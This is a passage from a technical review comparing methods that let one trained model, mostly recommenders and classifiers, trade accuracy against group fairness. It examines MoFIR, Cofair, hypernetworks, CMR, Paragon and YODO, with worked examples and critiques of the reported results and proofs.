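The classifier predicts yes when h is above 0. When γ is positive, that means s(x) is above −β/γ, so λ only moves the cut-off and every setting ranks people in the same order. A separately trained model can do more, since at a high λ it can give less weight to features that differ between men and women. Proposition 1 does not apply here because the network can't represent the separate optima, however long it trains.

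Taufiq and colleagues also tested their conditioned model on artificial data for which they could calculate the true frontier, and the model followed it closely. But each artificial person had only one feature, and the true frontier came from moving a cut-off along it, which is exactly what the model's design can do. The CelebA and Jigsaw models are more flexible. On CelebA, FiLM acts on the outputs of several layers. On Jigsaw, it rescales 768 features from the language model BERT just before the final layer, so the ranking of comments can change with λ.

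The separate models and the conditioned model were also trained on different values of λ. The 40 separate models used values spread evenly between 0 and 10, so only about four of them were below 1. The conditioned model used a logarithmic distribution, which gave values below 1 in six out of seven batches. The separate models may therefore have covered the accuracy-heavy end of the frontier thinly.

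### One model against nine for each backbone

*Loss-Conditioned Utility-Fairness Boundary Modeling for Medical Imaging* (2026) compares separate models with one conditioned model at the same settings. The task is to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, with equal error rates for men and women. The loss weights accuracy by 1 − w and fairness by w, with nine evenly spaced values of w from 0 to 1. For each of four backbones, the researchers trained nine separate models, one per value of w, and one conditioned model. They trained every model for 20 passes through the data.

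Each conditioned model starts identical to its ordinary backbone, with every FiLM scale at 1 and every shift at 0. It trains for accuracy alone during the first two passes, and training then draws one of the nine settings at random. After training, the researchers evaluated each model at the same nine settings and at up to 121 settings, most of which were not used in training.

| Backbone | Hypervolume: 9 separate models | Hypervolume: conditioned, 9 settings | Hypervolume: conditioned, 121 settings | Undominated points, in the same order |
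|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 4, 5, 11 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 5, 4, 11 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 5, 6, 7 |
| ViT-Small | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 3, 4, 14 |

When both approaches use nine settings, the conditioned models match the separate ones on ViT-Small and fall behind by 0.01 to 0.03 on the other backbones. Running the conditioned models at 121 settings adds undominated points but almost no hypervolume, so the extra settings fill in the frontier without extending it. At least 107 of the 121 settings are dominated, as are four to six of the nine separate models for each backbone.

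As a control, the researchers replaced the fairness loss with a second copy of the accuracy loss, so every setting had the same objective while the network still received w. On DenseNet-121, the results then bunched in a narrow region, whereas with the fairness loss they moved towards smaller gaps. The random variation that FiLM adds is therefore not enough to produce a frontier.

At the setting the researchers examine most closely, the ViT-Small model caught 83.33% of glaucoma cases for one gender and 82.67% for the other. They present this setting as the balanced point nearest the ideal on the test chart. Choosing from 121 settings on the test data favours those that did well by chance, so the gap might be larger for new patients.

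None of these studies tested a recommender. Their models make a yes-or-no prediction for each person, whereas a recommender's fairness depends on which items appear in thousands of lists. The studies report at most four fairness measures, all based on rates that change fairly smoothly as a prediction changes, unlike DP@K.

### A recommender that takes the weight as an input

Ge and colleagues had already built a conditioned recommender in 2022, by way of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and collecting rewards. Their model, MoFIR, takes the weight on accuracy, ω, as an input and treats each recommendation as a step in a sequence:

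- The state is the user's embedding and a summary of the last five items they responded to.
- The action is a list of items.
- The reward is a pair of numbers, one for accuracy and one for fairness. The accuracy reward is the share of the list that the user clicks. The fairness reward depends on the share of the list that comes from long-tail items, which here means the least popular 80% of the catalogue.

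The printed formula for MoFIR's fairness reward takes the larger of a list's long-tail share and 0.8, which would give a list with no long-tail items the same reward as one with 80%. The text describes a penalty for taking fairness too far, which fits taking the smaller of the two, since lists would then gain nothing by going beyond 80%. The results also fit this reading, because MoFIR's lists had roughly 77% to 83% long-tail items at K = 20 in its most fairness-heavy setting, whereas the printed formula would have rewarded pushing the share towards 100%.

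MoFIR has two networks that both receive ω. The actor takes the state and ω and proposes an ideal embedding for each place on the list, which the system fills with the closest real item. The critic takes the state, the list and ω, and estimates two totals, the accuracy reward and the fairness reward that will follow in the long run. Training adjusts the actor to raise

ω · (estimated accuracy reward) + (1 − ω) · (estimated fairness reward)

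Because the system records the two rewards separately, one recorded list can be used to train the network at every setting. A list of ten items with three clicks and four long-tail items has rewards of 0.3 and 0.4, which combine to 0.30 at ω = 1, 0.35 at ω = 0.5 and 0.39 at ω = 0.1. MoFIR draws one ω to generate recommendations, then draws several more and updates both networks on the same batch for all of them. Loss-conditional training, by contrast, uses each example at only one setting per step, whether it draws λ for each example or for each batch.

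MoFIR also feeds in the setting more simply than FiLM does, by adding ω to the input. In the first layer, this can only shift the features, because it adds an amount that depends on ω to each weighted sum. Any scaling has to happen in later layers. But MoFIR doesn't need a smooth approximation of fairness, because its rewards are plain counts that the critic learns to predict.

### An uneven response

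Ge and colleagues trained MoFIR once on each of three datasets: MovieLens-100K, the product-review site Ciao, and the online marketplace Etsy. They then evaluated it at three settings. Each cell gives NDCG@20 in per cent and the share of popular items in the top-20 lists.

| Weight on accuracy (ω) | Equivalent λ | MovieLens-100K | Ciao | Etsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 14.68 / 100% | 5.81 / 81% | 19.82 / 82% |
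| 0.5 | 1 | 14.37 / 89% | 3.49 / 34% | 9.80 / 64% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.60 / 23% | 1.58 / 17% | 4.43 / 23% |

On MovieLens, moving ω from 1.0 to 0.5 lowers the popular share by 11 percentage points and NDCG by only 2%. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the popular share by another 67 points and the remaining NDCG by 89%. NDCG therefore falls over six times as much per point of popular share removed in the second range as in the first. Most of the change in popular share happens below 0.5, so an operator who wanted popular items to fill about half of each list would have to search for the right value between 0.5 and 0.1.

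The same setting also gives different results on different datasets. At ω = 0.5, popular items fill 89% of the lists on MovieLens, 64% on Etsy and 34% on Ciao.

On Etsy, ω = 0.5 has a lower NDCG than a mixture of the other two settings. Serving ω = 1.0 to a random 69% of users and ω = 0.1 to the rest would give the same popular share, with an average NDCG of about 15.0 instead of 9.8. This may be because the reward counts clicks but ignores their position in the list. By Recall@20, which also ignores order, ω = 0.5 is slightly better than the mixture. At that setting, MoFIR seems to have kept many of the right items but ranked them lower.

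### Were MoFIR's rivals comparable?

MoFIR is far more accurate than the methods Ge and colleagues compared it with. On MovieLens, its NDCG@20 at ω = 1.0 was 14.68%, against 8.84% for the next best, another reinforcement-learning recommender called LIRD, and 4.71% for plain matrix factorisation, which supplies MoFIR's embeddings. But the fairness reward has no weight at ω = 1.0, so the lead must come from other things, such as the use of each user's recent clicks, and doesn't show how well MoFIR trades accuracy for fairness.

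The comparison included two other fairness methods, Singh and Joachims's linear programme for equal exposure and the multiple-gradient method Multi-FR. Both were built on models that ignore the order of a user's clicks. Ge and colleagues did not apply either method to LIRD, because LIRD's items depend on each other. They report that MoFIR at ω = 0.5 is much more accurate than a rival with a similar popular share, but part of that gap comes from MoFIR's stronger backbone.

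One way to remove that advantage is to compare each method with its own backbone without fairness. On MovieLens, with lists of 20:

| Method | NDCG@20 before fairness → after | Change in NDCG | Popular share before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoFIR, ω from 1.0 to 0.5 | 14.68 → 14.37 | −2% | 100% → 89% |
| Multi-FR on matrix factorisation | 4.71 → 4.57 | −3% | 98% → 70% |
| Multi-FR on BPR | 5.79 → 5.05 | −13% | 100% → 84% |
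| Linear programme on BPR | 5.79 → 4.33 | −25% | 100% → 91% |

Measured this way, Multi-FR on matrix factorisation lost about as much accuracy as MoFIR and removed more than twice as much of the popular share. Some of this may be because a weak recommender has less accuracy to lose. On Etsy, though, MoFIR at ω = 0.5 lost 51% of its NDCG and lowered the popular share by 19 points, while Multi-FR on BPR lost 15% and lowered it by 18 points. MoFIR was still more accurate in absolute terms on both datasets.

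Ge and colleagues' chart comparing whole frontiers includes Multi-FR only on NGCF, a graph-based backbone. On MovieLens, this version reduced the popular share only to 94%, compared with 70% for Multi-FR on matrix factorisation. The results also appear to contain a copying error, because the F1 scores for Multi-FR on matrix factorisation and on BPR match those of plain matrix factorisation to three decimal places at every list length, even though recall and NDCG differ.

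Ge and colleagues did not train a separate MoFIR model for each fixed ω with the same state, rewards and backbone. That comparison would have isolated the effect of conditioning, as the nine separate models per backbone do for glaucoma detection. Without it, we can't tell how much of the steep loss at ω = 0.1 comes from the data and how much comes from using one network for every setting.

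## How does a recommender with a fixed set of fairness levels work?

MoFIR accepts any weight between 0 and 1, but its results change mostly within one part of that range. Cofair, which Chen and colleagues presented at a workshop of the 2026 ACM Web Conference, replaces the continuous weight with a fixed set of fairness levels. The experiments use five levels, and Cofair trains a small adapter for each. An operator picks a level from 1 (most accurate) to 5 (fairest) and can switch levels without retraining.

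### One shared layer and five adapters

Cofair starts from a user's ordinary embedding e_u, a row of 64 numbers from a backbone such as BPR or LightGCN. Three small networks, each a single layer deep, turn it into an embedding for level t:

- The shared layer, which all levels use, computes s_u = S(e_u).
- The adapter for level t computes p_u,t = P_t(e_u).
- The output layer joins the two rows and turns their 128 numbers back into 64: e_u,t = O([s_u ; p_u,t]).

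Each extra level adds an adapter of about 4,200 weights, which is about 1% of the roughly 387,000 numbers in the embeddings of the 6,040 MovieLens-1M users. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the shared layer turns 64 numbers into 64 numbers, so it does not compress anything, although they describe it as a form of compression that keeps what every level needs.

Only the user's embedding changes with the fairness level, so all five levels use the same item embeddings. Separate models can also learn different item embeddings for each level.

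An operator who wants a result between levels 3 and 4 can't ask for one. Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, built an adapter with a continuous setting for language models. It multiplies each internal feature by a gate

1 − log₂(ω + 1) / (1 + e^x)

where x is a number that the adapter computes for that feature and ω is the strength, from 0 to 1. At ω = 0, the gate is 1 and the feature passes through unchanged. If x is 0, the gate is 0.71 at ω = 0.5 and 0.5 at ω = 1. Masoudian and colleagues trained the adapter only at full strength, yet in their search experiments the balance between fairness and performance moved steadily as they raised ω. Cofair does the reverse, optimising every setting it offers and offering nothing in between.

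### One training step and one request

Cofair's fairness signal comes from an adversary D, a two-layer network that tries to predict gender from the embedding at any level. Let q_t(u) be the probability that D gives to user u's true gender at level t. The fairness loss for that user is

L_fair,t(u) = ln q_t(u)

This is 0 when the adversary is certain and correct, and −0.69 when it gives the true gender a probability of 0.5. Lower values count as fairer. The full objective is

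(1/T) Σ_t [L_rec,t + λ_t · L_fair,t] + β · Σ_u Σ_t softplus(L_fair,t+1(u) − L_fair,t(u))

where T is the number of levels and softplus(x) = ln(1 + e^x) is a smooth version of "x if positive, otherwise 0". The last term is the per-user regulariser, which grows when a user is easier to identify at a stricter level than at the level below.

One training step goes as follows:

1. Pass the embeddings of the users in a batch through the shared layer once and through all five adapters, which gives five embeddings per user.
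2. Update the adversary to predict gender better from these embeddings.
3. With each of the five embeddings, score an item the user chose and one they did not. Compute the five BPR losses, the five fairness losses and the regulariser.
4. Update the shared, adapter and output layers to lower the objective.

Training also recomputes the weights λ_t from time to time. Each batch trains every level, whereas loss-conditional training draws a single λ for each batch or example. The objective as written adjusts only Cofair's own layers, which suggests the embeddings e_u come from a backbone trained beforehand.

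Suppose a film service is set to level 3 when Ida opens the page. The system runs her stored embedding through the shared layer, adapter 3 and the output layer, then ranks the films. It doesn't use the adversary or the other four adapters, and it doesn't need Ida's gender as an input. If the operator switches to level 4, only the adapter changes.

### Does the adversary limit the gap between groups?

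Chen and colleagues support the design with a lemma and a theorem. Lemma 1 concerns any function G of the embedding that takes values between 0 and 1, such as a predicted preference. The gap is the difference between the two groups' averages of G. The adversary's score is

(average of 1 − D over group 0) + (average of D over group 1)

According to the lemma, the gap is at most the highest score that any adversary can reach.

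This is true of every recommender, however unfair. An adversary that ignores the embedding and always outputs 0.5 scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the highest score is at least 1. The gap cannot exceed 1, because it is the difference between two averages that lie between 0 and 1.

The proof contains a useful bound, however. It shows that the adversary D = 1 − G scores exactly 1 plus the gap, so the gap is at most the highest score minus 1. The last line of the proof omits the minus 1. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018), whose argument the lemma follows, includes it in the definition of the score. If the best adversary identifies 60% of each group correctly, its score is 1.2. The lemma as stated limits the gap to 1.2, and the corrected version limits it to 0.2.

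The corrected bound also covers recommendation lists. Whether a film is in a user's top ten is a yes-or-no function of the embedding, so in this example the shares of men and women who get any one film differ by at most 20 percentage points. (This assumes that the service doesn't filter out films a user has already seen, since a user's history can carry information that the embedding lacks.)

Cofair doesn't train on this score, though. Its loss adds up logarithms over all users, so the larger group counts for more. Madras and colleagues show the problem with an invented population in which 95% of people belong to one group. A trait occurs in 40% of the small group and 3% of the large one. Most people with the trait still belong to the large group, so an adversary trained with a logarithmic loss assigns everyone to the large group and finds no gap. An adversary that weights the groups equally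 finds a gap of 0.37.

The groups in MovieLens-1M are less lopsided. *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (Ganhör, Penz and colleagues, 2022) reports 4,331 men and 1,709 women. But if 60% of the women and 30% of the men shared a trait, most people with that trait would still be men. The adversary would give those people a higher probability of being women, which would provide some signal for training, but the adversary's best guess would still be "man" for everyone.

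The bound also requires the best possible adversary, but training uses only a small network that must adapt as the recommender changes. Ganhör and colleagues tested a different recommender with a new attacker, as in Bose and Hamilton's check, and the attacker consistently recovered gender better than the adversary had. On MovieLens-1M, adversarial training lowered the attacker's balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of men and women it identifies correctly) from 0.707 to 0.572. The adversary's score in the lemma is twice the balanced accuracy, so the corrected bound for that model can't be lower than 0.14. Chen and colleagues don't report such an attack on Cofair.

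### Does every user get a fairer result at each level?

According to Theorem 1, if training reaches the minimum of the objective, each user's demographic parity gap at level t + 1 should be no larger than at level t. But a parity gap is a difference between two group averages, so a single user doesn't have one. In the proof, Chen and colleagues replace ln q_t(u) with a per-user gap that they never define.

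The claim doesn't hold for q_t(u) either. The regulariser is one weighted term among several, so training can let a user become easier to identify at a stricter level if the other terms improve by more than the weighted regulariser worsens. When L_fair,t(u) is the same at two neighbouring levels, softplus is ln 2 = 0.693. If L_fair,t(u) is 0.1 higher at the stricter level, softplus rises to 0.744. Breaking the inequality by 0.1 therefore adds only 0.051β to the objective, and Chen and colleagues search for β between 0 and 1.

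A penalty weight can't always replace a limit, as the example of model B in the second section showed. Ramirez and colleagues prove this with a small problem in which every choice of weight gives a solution that either breaks the limit or meets it with the worst possible value of the objective. They exempt classical methods that penalise only violations, but softplus isn't one of these because it is also positive when the inequality holds.

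A lower q_t(u) is not always fairer, either. If the embeddings contain no information about gender, the adversary's best prediction on MovieLens-1M is a 72% chance of "man" for every user. Lowering q_t(u) for a man from 0.72 to 0.4 counts as progress in the formula, although it makes his embedding look like a typical woman's.

### How the weights rise from level to level

Setting five weights by hand would take a search, so Cofair derives each from the one before:

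λ_(t+1) = λ_t + η · [1 − (L_t − L_(t+1)) / L_t]

Here L_t is the fairness loss at level t and η is a step size. The expression in brackets simplifies to L_(t+1) / L_t. Both losses are negative, so the ratio is positive and the weight increases with each level. If L_t is −0.50 and L_(t+1) is −0.60, the weight rises by 1.2η. If fairness has not improved, the weight rises by η.

The weight therefore rises most where fairness has already improved most. Chen and colleagues say instead that too little improvement decreases λ_(t+1) and so makes fairness more critical, but this description doesn't fully hold whether the loss is negative or positive. With the loss as they define it, too little improvement does lead to a smaller weight, but a smaller weight makes fairness matter less. If the loss were positive, as in the simplified version in Lemma 1, too little improvement would make fairness matter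 more, but by increasing the weight.

The practical effect is probably small. Neighbouring levels should have similar losses, so the ratio stays near 1 and the weights rise in nearly even steps. With a starting weight of 0.1 and η = 0.1, they would be roughly 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, a fivefold increase from the first level to the last. With a starting weight of 1, the same steps raise the weight by only 40%. This would explain why a larger starting weight made Cofair fairer on average but its levels more alike. A larger η spread the levels further apart and lowered accuracy. The designer therefore chooses the range of the five levels before training and has to retrain the model to change it.

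### Results against retrained methods

Chen and colleagues tested Cofair on MovieLens-1M and on Lastfm-360K, a set of music-listening records from 48,386 users, with gender as the sensitive attribute and BPR and LightGCN as backbones. They compared it with four other fairness methods:

- ComFair is Bose and Hamilton's set of adversarial filters.
- FairRec splits each user's embedding into a part that reveals gender and a part that hides it.
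- FairGo filters both user and item embeddings and adds an adversary that looks at each user's neighbourhood in the graph.
- AFRL, by Zhu, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *Adaptive Fair Representation Learning for Personalized Fairness in Recommendations via Information Alignment*, lets users choose which attributes to hide but not how strongly.

These methods were retrained for every point on their curves, while Cofair produced its curve from one training run. Cofair had the best curve in 15 of the 16 comparisons, which covered every combination of two datasets, two backbones, two accuracy measures and two fairness measures. The exception was recall against DP@10 for BPR on MovieLens-1M, where it came second. Cofair also usually covered a wider range of fairness, though some rivals matched or exceeded its range with LightGCN on Lastfm-360K.

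The 16 comparisons are not independent, because each combination of dataset and backbone contributes four, all computed from the same lists. Chen and colleagues report significant differences (p < 0.05) but give no hypervolumes, so the size of the lead is unclear.

The Cofair experiment, like MoFIR's, doesn't include the same model trained separately for each setting, which here would mean one adapter and one fixed λ. The rival methods differ from Cofair in other ways besides being retrained, so its lead could come from its extra layers or its tuning. The experiment also can't show whether sharing one network between five levels lowers quality.

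### Taking Cofair apart

Chen and colleagues print exact scores for each level only in their ablation study, which removes one component at a time. They don't name the dataset or backbone for this study, but their study of λ, η and β uses BPR on MovieLens-1M. Each cell gives NDCG@10 (higher is better), then DP@10 (lower is fairer).

| Level | Cofair | No per-user regulariser | No adaptive weights | No shared layer |
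|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2015 / 0.2707 | 0.2080 / 0.2727 | 0.2073 / 0.2802 | 0.2050 / 0.2828 |
| 2 | 0.1996 / 0.2508 | 0.2067 / 0.2691 | 0.2069 / 0.2785 | 0.2044 / 0.2716 |
| 3 | 0.1980 / 0.2329 | 0.2064 / 0.2652 | 0.2073 / 0.2832 | 0.2051 / 0.2623 |
| 4 | 0.1987 / 0.2017 | 0.2033 / 0.2601 | 0.2076 / 0.2803 | 0.2027 / 0.2505 |
| 5 | 0.1913 / 0.1891 | 0.2028 / 0.2068 | 0.2063 / 0.2783 | 0.1945 / 0.2403 |

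From level 1 to level 5, Cofair's DP@10 falls by 30% and its NDCG@10 by 5%. The last step accounts for 73% of the total loss of accuracy but only 15% of the gain in fairness.

Level 4 is fairer and slightly more accurate than level 3, so an operator has no reason to choose level 3. The difference in NDCG is only 0.0007, which may be chance. In the column without adaptive weights, all five levels have the same fairness weight but still differ by up to 0.0013 in NDCG and 0.005 in DP@10, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The difference in DP@10 between levels 3 and 4 is much larger, at 0.031. Even if the NDCG difference is chance, level 4 is much fairer than level 3 and about as accurate.

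Without adapters, nothing in the network depends on the level, so all five levels gave the same result, 0.2044 / 0.2615. Without adaptive weights, the levels differ only by noise, so the rising λ_t separates them. Without the shared layer, the levels still differ, but levels 3 and 4 of the full Cofair model both dominate the fairest level of this version.

### What the per-user regulariser adds

Without the regulariser, level 5 scores 0.2028 / 0.2068, which dominates Cofair's levels 1, 2 and 3. This variant also has a perfect controllability score, because each step up in level lowers both accuracy and DP@10. Cofair scores 0.9 on controllability because its levels 3 and 4 are out of order on accuracy.

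The regulariser makes the steps between levels more even. Without it, levels 1 to 4 are nearly the same, and 81% of the fall in DP@10 comes between levels 4 and 5. With it, no step accounts for more than 38%. One reason may be that the penalty pushes neighbouring levels apart. For each user and each pair of neighbouring levels, it equals ln(1 + q_(t+1)/q_t), which training can lower by hiding gender better at the stricter level or revealing it more at the looser one. The penalty can't separate the levels alone, as the column without adaptive weights shows.

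An operator could get even steps without the regulariser by mixing levels. Serving level 1 of the unregularised variant to a random 40% of users and level 5 to the rest gives an average NDCG@10 of 0.2049. The DP@10 should be at most about 0.233, because mixing two sets of lists never gives a higher Jensen–Shannon divergence than the weighted average of their separate divergences. Cofair's level 3 has a DP@10 of about 0.233 and a lower NDCG@10 of 0.1980.

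The regulariser's benefit is clearer at the fairest levels. Cofair's levels 4 and 5 reach a DP@10 of 0.2017 and 0.1891, while none of the variants gets below 0.2068. On this group measure, the regulariser extends the range of fairness and spaces the levels more evenly, but average NDCG@10 is 3.7% lower. Chen and colleagues designed the regulariser to ensure that users become harder to identify at each stricter level, but they don't report how many do.

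FairMI was not among the four competing methods, but its scores from the first section (0.2022 / 0.1381) would dominate all five of Cofair's levels if the ablation also used MovieLens-1M and BPR. The two studies define their measures the same way but may have split the data differently.

### Adding Cofair to other methods

Chen and colleagues also attached Cofair's levels to each of the four rival methods, using only BPR on MovieLens-1M. Each combination needed one training run instead of one per trade-off point, and covered a wider range of fairness than the original method. They report that the combinations matched or improved on the original trade-offs, often with a lower DP@10 or EOpp@10 at a similar NDCG@10, but they show these results only as curves. The results suggest that the levels don't depend on one particular way of removing gender information. Combining the levels with AFRL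 could in principle let a user choose which attributes to hide and how strongly, but the experiment covered only gender.

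## Can the setting choose the model's weights?

Cofair keeps most of its weights the same at every fairness level and swaps only a small adapter. A network conditioned with FiLM keeps nearly all its weights the same and rescales some of its features. Other methods use the trade-off parameter λ to set the weights themselves, either by generating them with a second network or by combining the weights of models trained for different aims. In principle, this brings an adjustable model closer to a set of separate models, which also have different weights for each λ.

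These methods often represent the balance between objectives as a preference vector. It has one weight per objective, and the weights sum to 1. MoFIR, for example, uses ω and 1 − ω.

### Networks that output weights

A hypernetwork takes the preference vector as input and outputs the weights of a target network, which makes the predictions. In *Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2020) used one to learn a whole frontier in a single training run. Training is loss-conditional, meaning that each step draws a random preference vector r and updates only the hypernetwork to lower the weighted loss Σ r_i · ℓ_i, where ℓ_i is the loss for objective i. The designer has to choose how often to draw each setting, and Navon and colleagues favour the extremes. With two objectives, their distribution gives one or the other more than 90% of the weight in about two-thirds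 of draws.

They also built a version that can reach models in a dent of the frontier, such as model B in the second section. In this version, r sets a target ratio between the losses through r₁ℓ₁ = r₂ℓ₂. With r = (0.8, 0.2), it searches for an undominated model whose second loss is four times its first. An operator can check this ratio directly, but the ratio's meaning changes if the designer rescales either loss.

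Navon and colleagues prove that the best weights change smoothly with the preferences, which makes them learnable. But the proof covers only a small range around a given setting and requires the loss to have no flat directions there. Over a wider range, a recommender's best model can jump, as it does from A to C at λ = 0.16. A dot-product recommender also always has flat directions, because rotating all the user and item embeddings together changes the weights but not the scores. A smooth map may still exist, but the proof doesn't guarantee one.

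The fairness experiments used three sets of personal records and three losses, one for prediction and two for gaps between groups in false positives and false negatives. The table gives hypervolumes (higher is better). The separate models were trained for ten preference vectors.

| Dataset | Separate models, weighted sum | Hypernetwork, weighted sum | Separate models, target ratio | Hypernetwork, target ratio |
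|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.628 | 0.658 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| Default | 0.522 | 0.551 | 0.537 | 0.548 |
| Bank | 0.704 | 0.730 | 0.713 | 0.748 |

The hypernetwork is ahead in every comparison, but Navon and colleagues also tuned it more carefully. They chose its training options by hypervolume. For the separate models, they chose the options at a single preference vector and reused them for the other vectors.

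### A hypernetwork in a shopping app

In a simple hypernetwork, the last layer connects every hidden unit to every target weight, so with 100 hidden units that layer is about 100 times as large as the target network. This makes it impractical to generate every weight of an industrial recommender, which can have tens of billions of parameters.

In *Controllable Multi-Objective Re-ranking with Policy Hypernetworks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023; not the Cofair team) therefore generate only the layers that need to respond to the preferences, such as the last few. The item embeddings and other large layers stay the same at every setting. Their system, CMR, handles the final re-ranking stage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping app, where it picks a list of 10 items from 20 candidates.

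During training, the method draws random preference weights, builds a list, and scores it with a weighted sum of utilities. If the list scores higher than the one Taobao showed, the update makes the model more likely to pick the items in it. A separate model, trained beforehand on user records, predicts clicks. The other utilities are plain counts, as in MoFIR.

One utility, called flow control, sets a minimum exposure share for a group of items, such as those from a protected minority or from new sellers. The penalty is the share of pages that miss the minimum, but it applies only if the batch as a whole also misses it. Suppose the minimum is 20% and a batch has four pages of ten items. If the group fills 0, 1, 3 and 5 places, it has 22.5% of the exposure, so there is no penalty. If it fills 0, 1, 3 and 3 places, it has 17.5%, and the penalty is 0.5 because two of the four pages fall short.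 The rule therefore controls exposure across users without forcing every list to be balanced.

In a live test, Chen and colleagues randomly varied the system's weights as it served users and measured the effect on four aims, including exposure for new content. Raising an aim's weight from 0 to 1 improved the measure of that aim by 1.4% to 7%. These changes are relative, so even a 7% gain would raise a group's share of exposure only from 10% to 10.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute the narrow range partly to the short list of candidates.

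A seven-day test then compared CMR with Taobao's existing pipeline, which engineers had tuned by hand for years. Clicks per user rose by 0.62% and the exposure share of new content by 4.27%, so the old pipeline was not on the frontier. But CMR replaced the whole pipeline with a new re-ranker, and the researchers tuned its preference weights by hand, so the gains don't isolate the benefit of generating the model's weights.

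An offline test on public advertising data gives more reason for caution. As the accuracy weight fell from 1 to 0, CMR's diversity score rose only from 0.6480 to 0.6485, which is within the variation between training runs. MMR, a greedy re-ranker that avoids items similar to those already on the list, raised the same score from 0.6454 to 0.6656. At accuracy weights of 0 and 0.5, MMR was both more accurate and more diverse than CMR.

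### Generating adapters from noise

Shen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Paragon*, replace the hypernetwork with a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use. They first train a recommender for accuracy and freeze it. They then train a collection of small adapters for its last layer, each for a different balance between accuracy and diversity. These adapters become the training data for the diffusion model:

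1. Take a trained adapter and add a known amount of random noise to its weights.
2. Train the diffusion model to predict the noise from the noisy adapter and the preference weights.
3. To make a new adapter, start from pure noise and repeatedly remove the noise that the model predicts for the requested preferences.

The preference weights are sometimes hidden during training, so the model also learns to predict noise without them. At generation time, the difference between the predictions with and without the weights is exaggerated to make the adapter match the requested preferences more closely. If the model predicts 0.30 for one entry with the weights and 0.20 without them, a guidance strength of 0.5 gives 1.5 × 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.35.

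A hypernetwork learns directly from the recommendation loss, while Paragon learns to imitate finished adapters. As the preferences changed, Paragon's accuracy and diversity scores closely followed those of retrained models, with correlations of at least 0.84 across three backbones and three datasets. CMR was less reliable in the same tests. On Amazon grocery data with the SASRec backbone, its accuracy had a correlation of −0.70 with that of the retrained models.

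There is less evidence on fairness. On MovieLens-1M, Shen and colleagues gave Paragon a fairness weight of either 0 or 1. The NDCG gap between men and women was consistently smaller at 1, with little change in accuracy or diversity. This shows that Paragon can switch fairness on and off, but not that it can set a level in between. When Jia and colleagues tried to use it to adjust the trade-off between accuracy and the gender gap continuously, it produced only one undominated point.

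### Why averaging two good models can fail

Mixing the weights of two trained models requires no generator, but it can destroy what both have learned. In the toy example from the first section, Ida's embedding is (0.9, 0.1), *Alien* is (1, 0) and *Casablanca* is (0, 1). Suppose another training run learns the same tastes but with the two numbers in the opposite order, so Ida is (0.1, 0.9), *Alien* is (0, 1) and *Casablanca* is (1, 0). Both models give Ida a score of 0.9 for *Alien* and 0.1 for *Casablanca*.

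Averaging their weights gives (0.5, 0.5) for all four users and two of the films. *Brazil* stays at (0.6, 0.6), so it ranks first for everyone and the other two films tie. Although the two models make identical recommendations, their average no longer reflects users' individual tastes. The same can happen when averaging larger networks whose hidden units are in different orders.

Starting both models from the same trained network reduces the problem. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned copies of a language model on different rewards and then interpolated their weights. On two summarisation tasks, the interpolated models did about as well as models trained separately for each balance of the rewards. They argue that the shared starting point keeps the copies close together, and note that interpolation fails for networks trained from scratch.

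### Training the whole line at once

YODO, short for "You Only Debias Once", avoids the problem by training the mixtures directly. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, give one classifier two sets of weights, ω₁ and ω₂, and compute the weights for a setting α between 0 and 1 as

θ = (1 − α) · ω₁ + α · ω₂

Each training step draws α evenly from that range, mixes the two sets, and lowers

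L_pred + α · L_fair + β · cos²(ω₁, ω₂)

where L_pred is the prediction loss, and L_fair is the difference between two groups' average predicted probabilities. Here α acts as λ, and it also sets the position on the line between ω₁ and ω₂. The update changes ω₁ in proportion to 1 − α and ω₂ in proportion to α. When α is close to 0, nearly all the change goes to ω₁ and nearly all of it serves accuracy.

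The last term keeps the two sets apart. If they were identical, α would have no effect on the weights. The term is the squared cosine of the angle between the sets, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For ω₁ = (3, 1) and ω₂ = (1, 3), it is 6² / (10 × 10) = 0.36. The term may have little effect in practice, because two long sets of random numbers centred on zero are almost perpendicular to begin with. It matters only if training pulls them together.

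The loss at α = 1 still includes L_pred in full, so the fair end of the line, ω₂, is a model trained at λ = 1. It is not the fairest model possible, although Han and colleagues describe it as the fairness optimum. They tried to extend the range by multiplying L_fair by up to 5. This improved fairness, but with the multiplier at 5, accuracy fell even at the accurate end of the line, and the lowest error rate was higher than the highest error rate of the original version.

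Han and colleagues compared YODO with 20 separate models whose fairness weights ran from 0.05 to 1 in equal steps. The tests covered four sets of census records, with gender or race as the sensitive attribute, and the CelebA face photographs, with gender or age. On the face data, the models predicted whether a person was labelled attractive or smiling. YODO's frontier matched the separate models' in most cases and was sometimes better. This comparison is fairer than Taufiq and colleagues' because both approaches covered the same range of weights, but Han and colleagues show the results mainly as curves, without hypervolumes.

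On the Adult and KDD Census records and on CelebA, YODO was also both more accurate and fairer than a plain model with no fairness term. This may be because YODO trains two sets of weights instead of one, which Han and colleagues suggest gives it a richer space to search. Training a YODO model without L_fair would have tested this. YODO's curves were also smoother than those of the separate models, especially on CelebA. Neighbouring settings in YODO share almost the same weights, so their errors are similar, whereas each separate model has its own random variation.

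As a check, Han and colleagues trained the two ends as separate networks and then interpolated between them. The error rate was high at α = 0.5, so joint training is necessary. All their models were classifiers, so the results may not carry over to DP@K.

### Merging specialist recommenders

RecSoup, which Jia and colleagues published in November 2026, merges finished recommenders. Its designers start from a base model and train one specialist per objective, such as accuracy and fairness. The difference between a specialist's weights and the base model's is its task vector, τ. The merged model is

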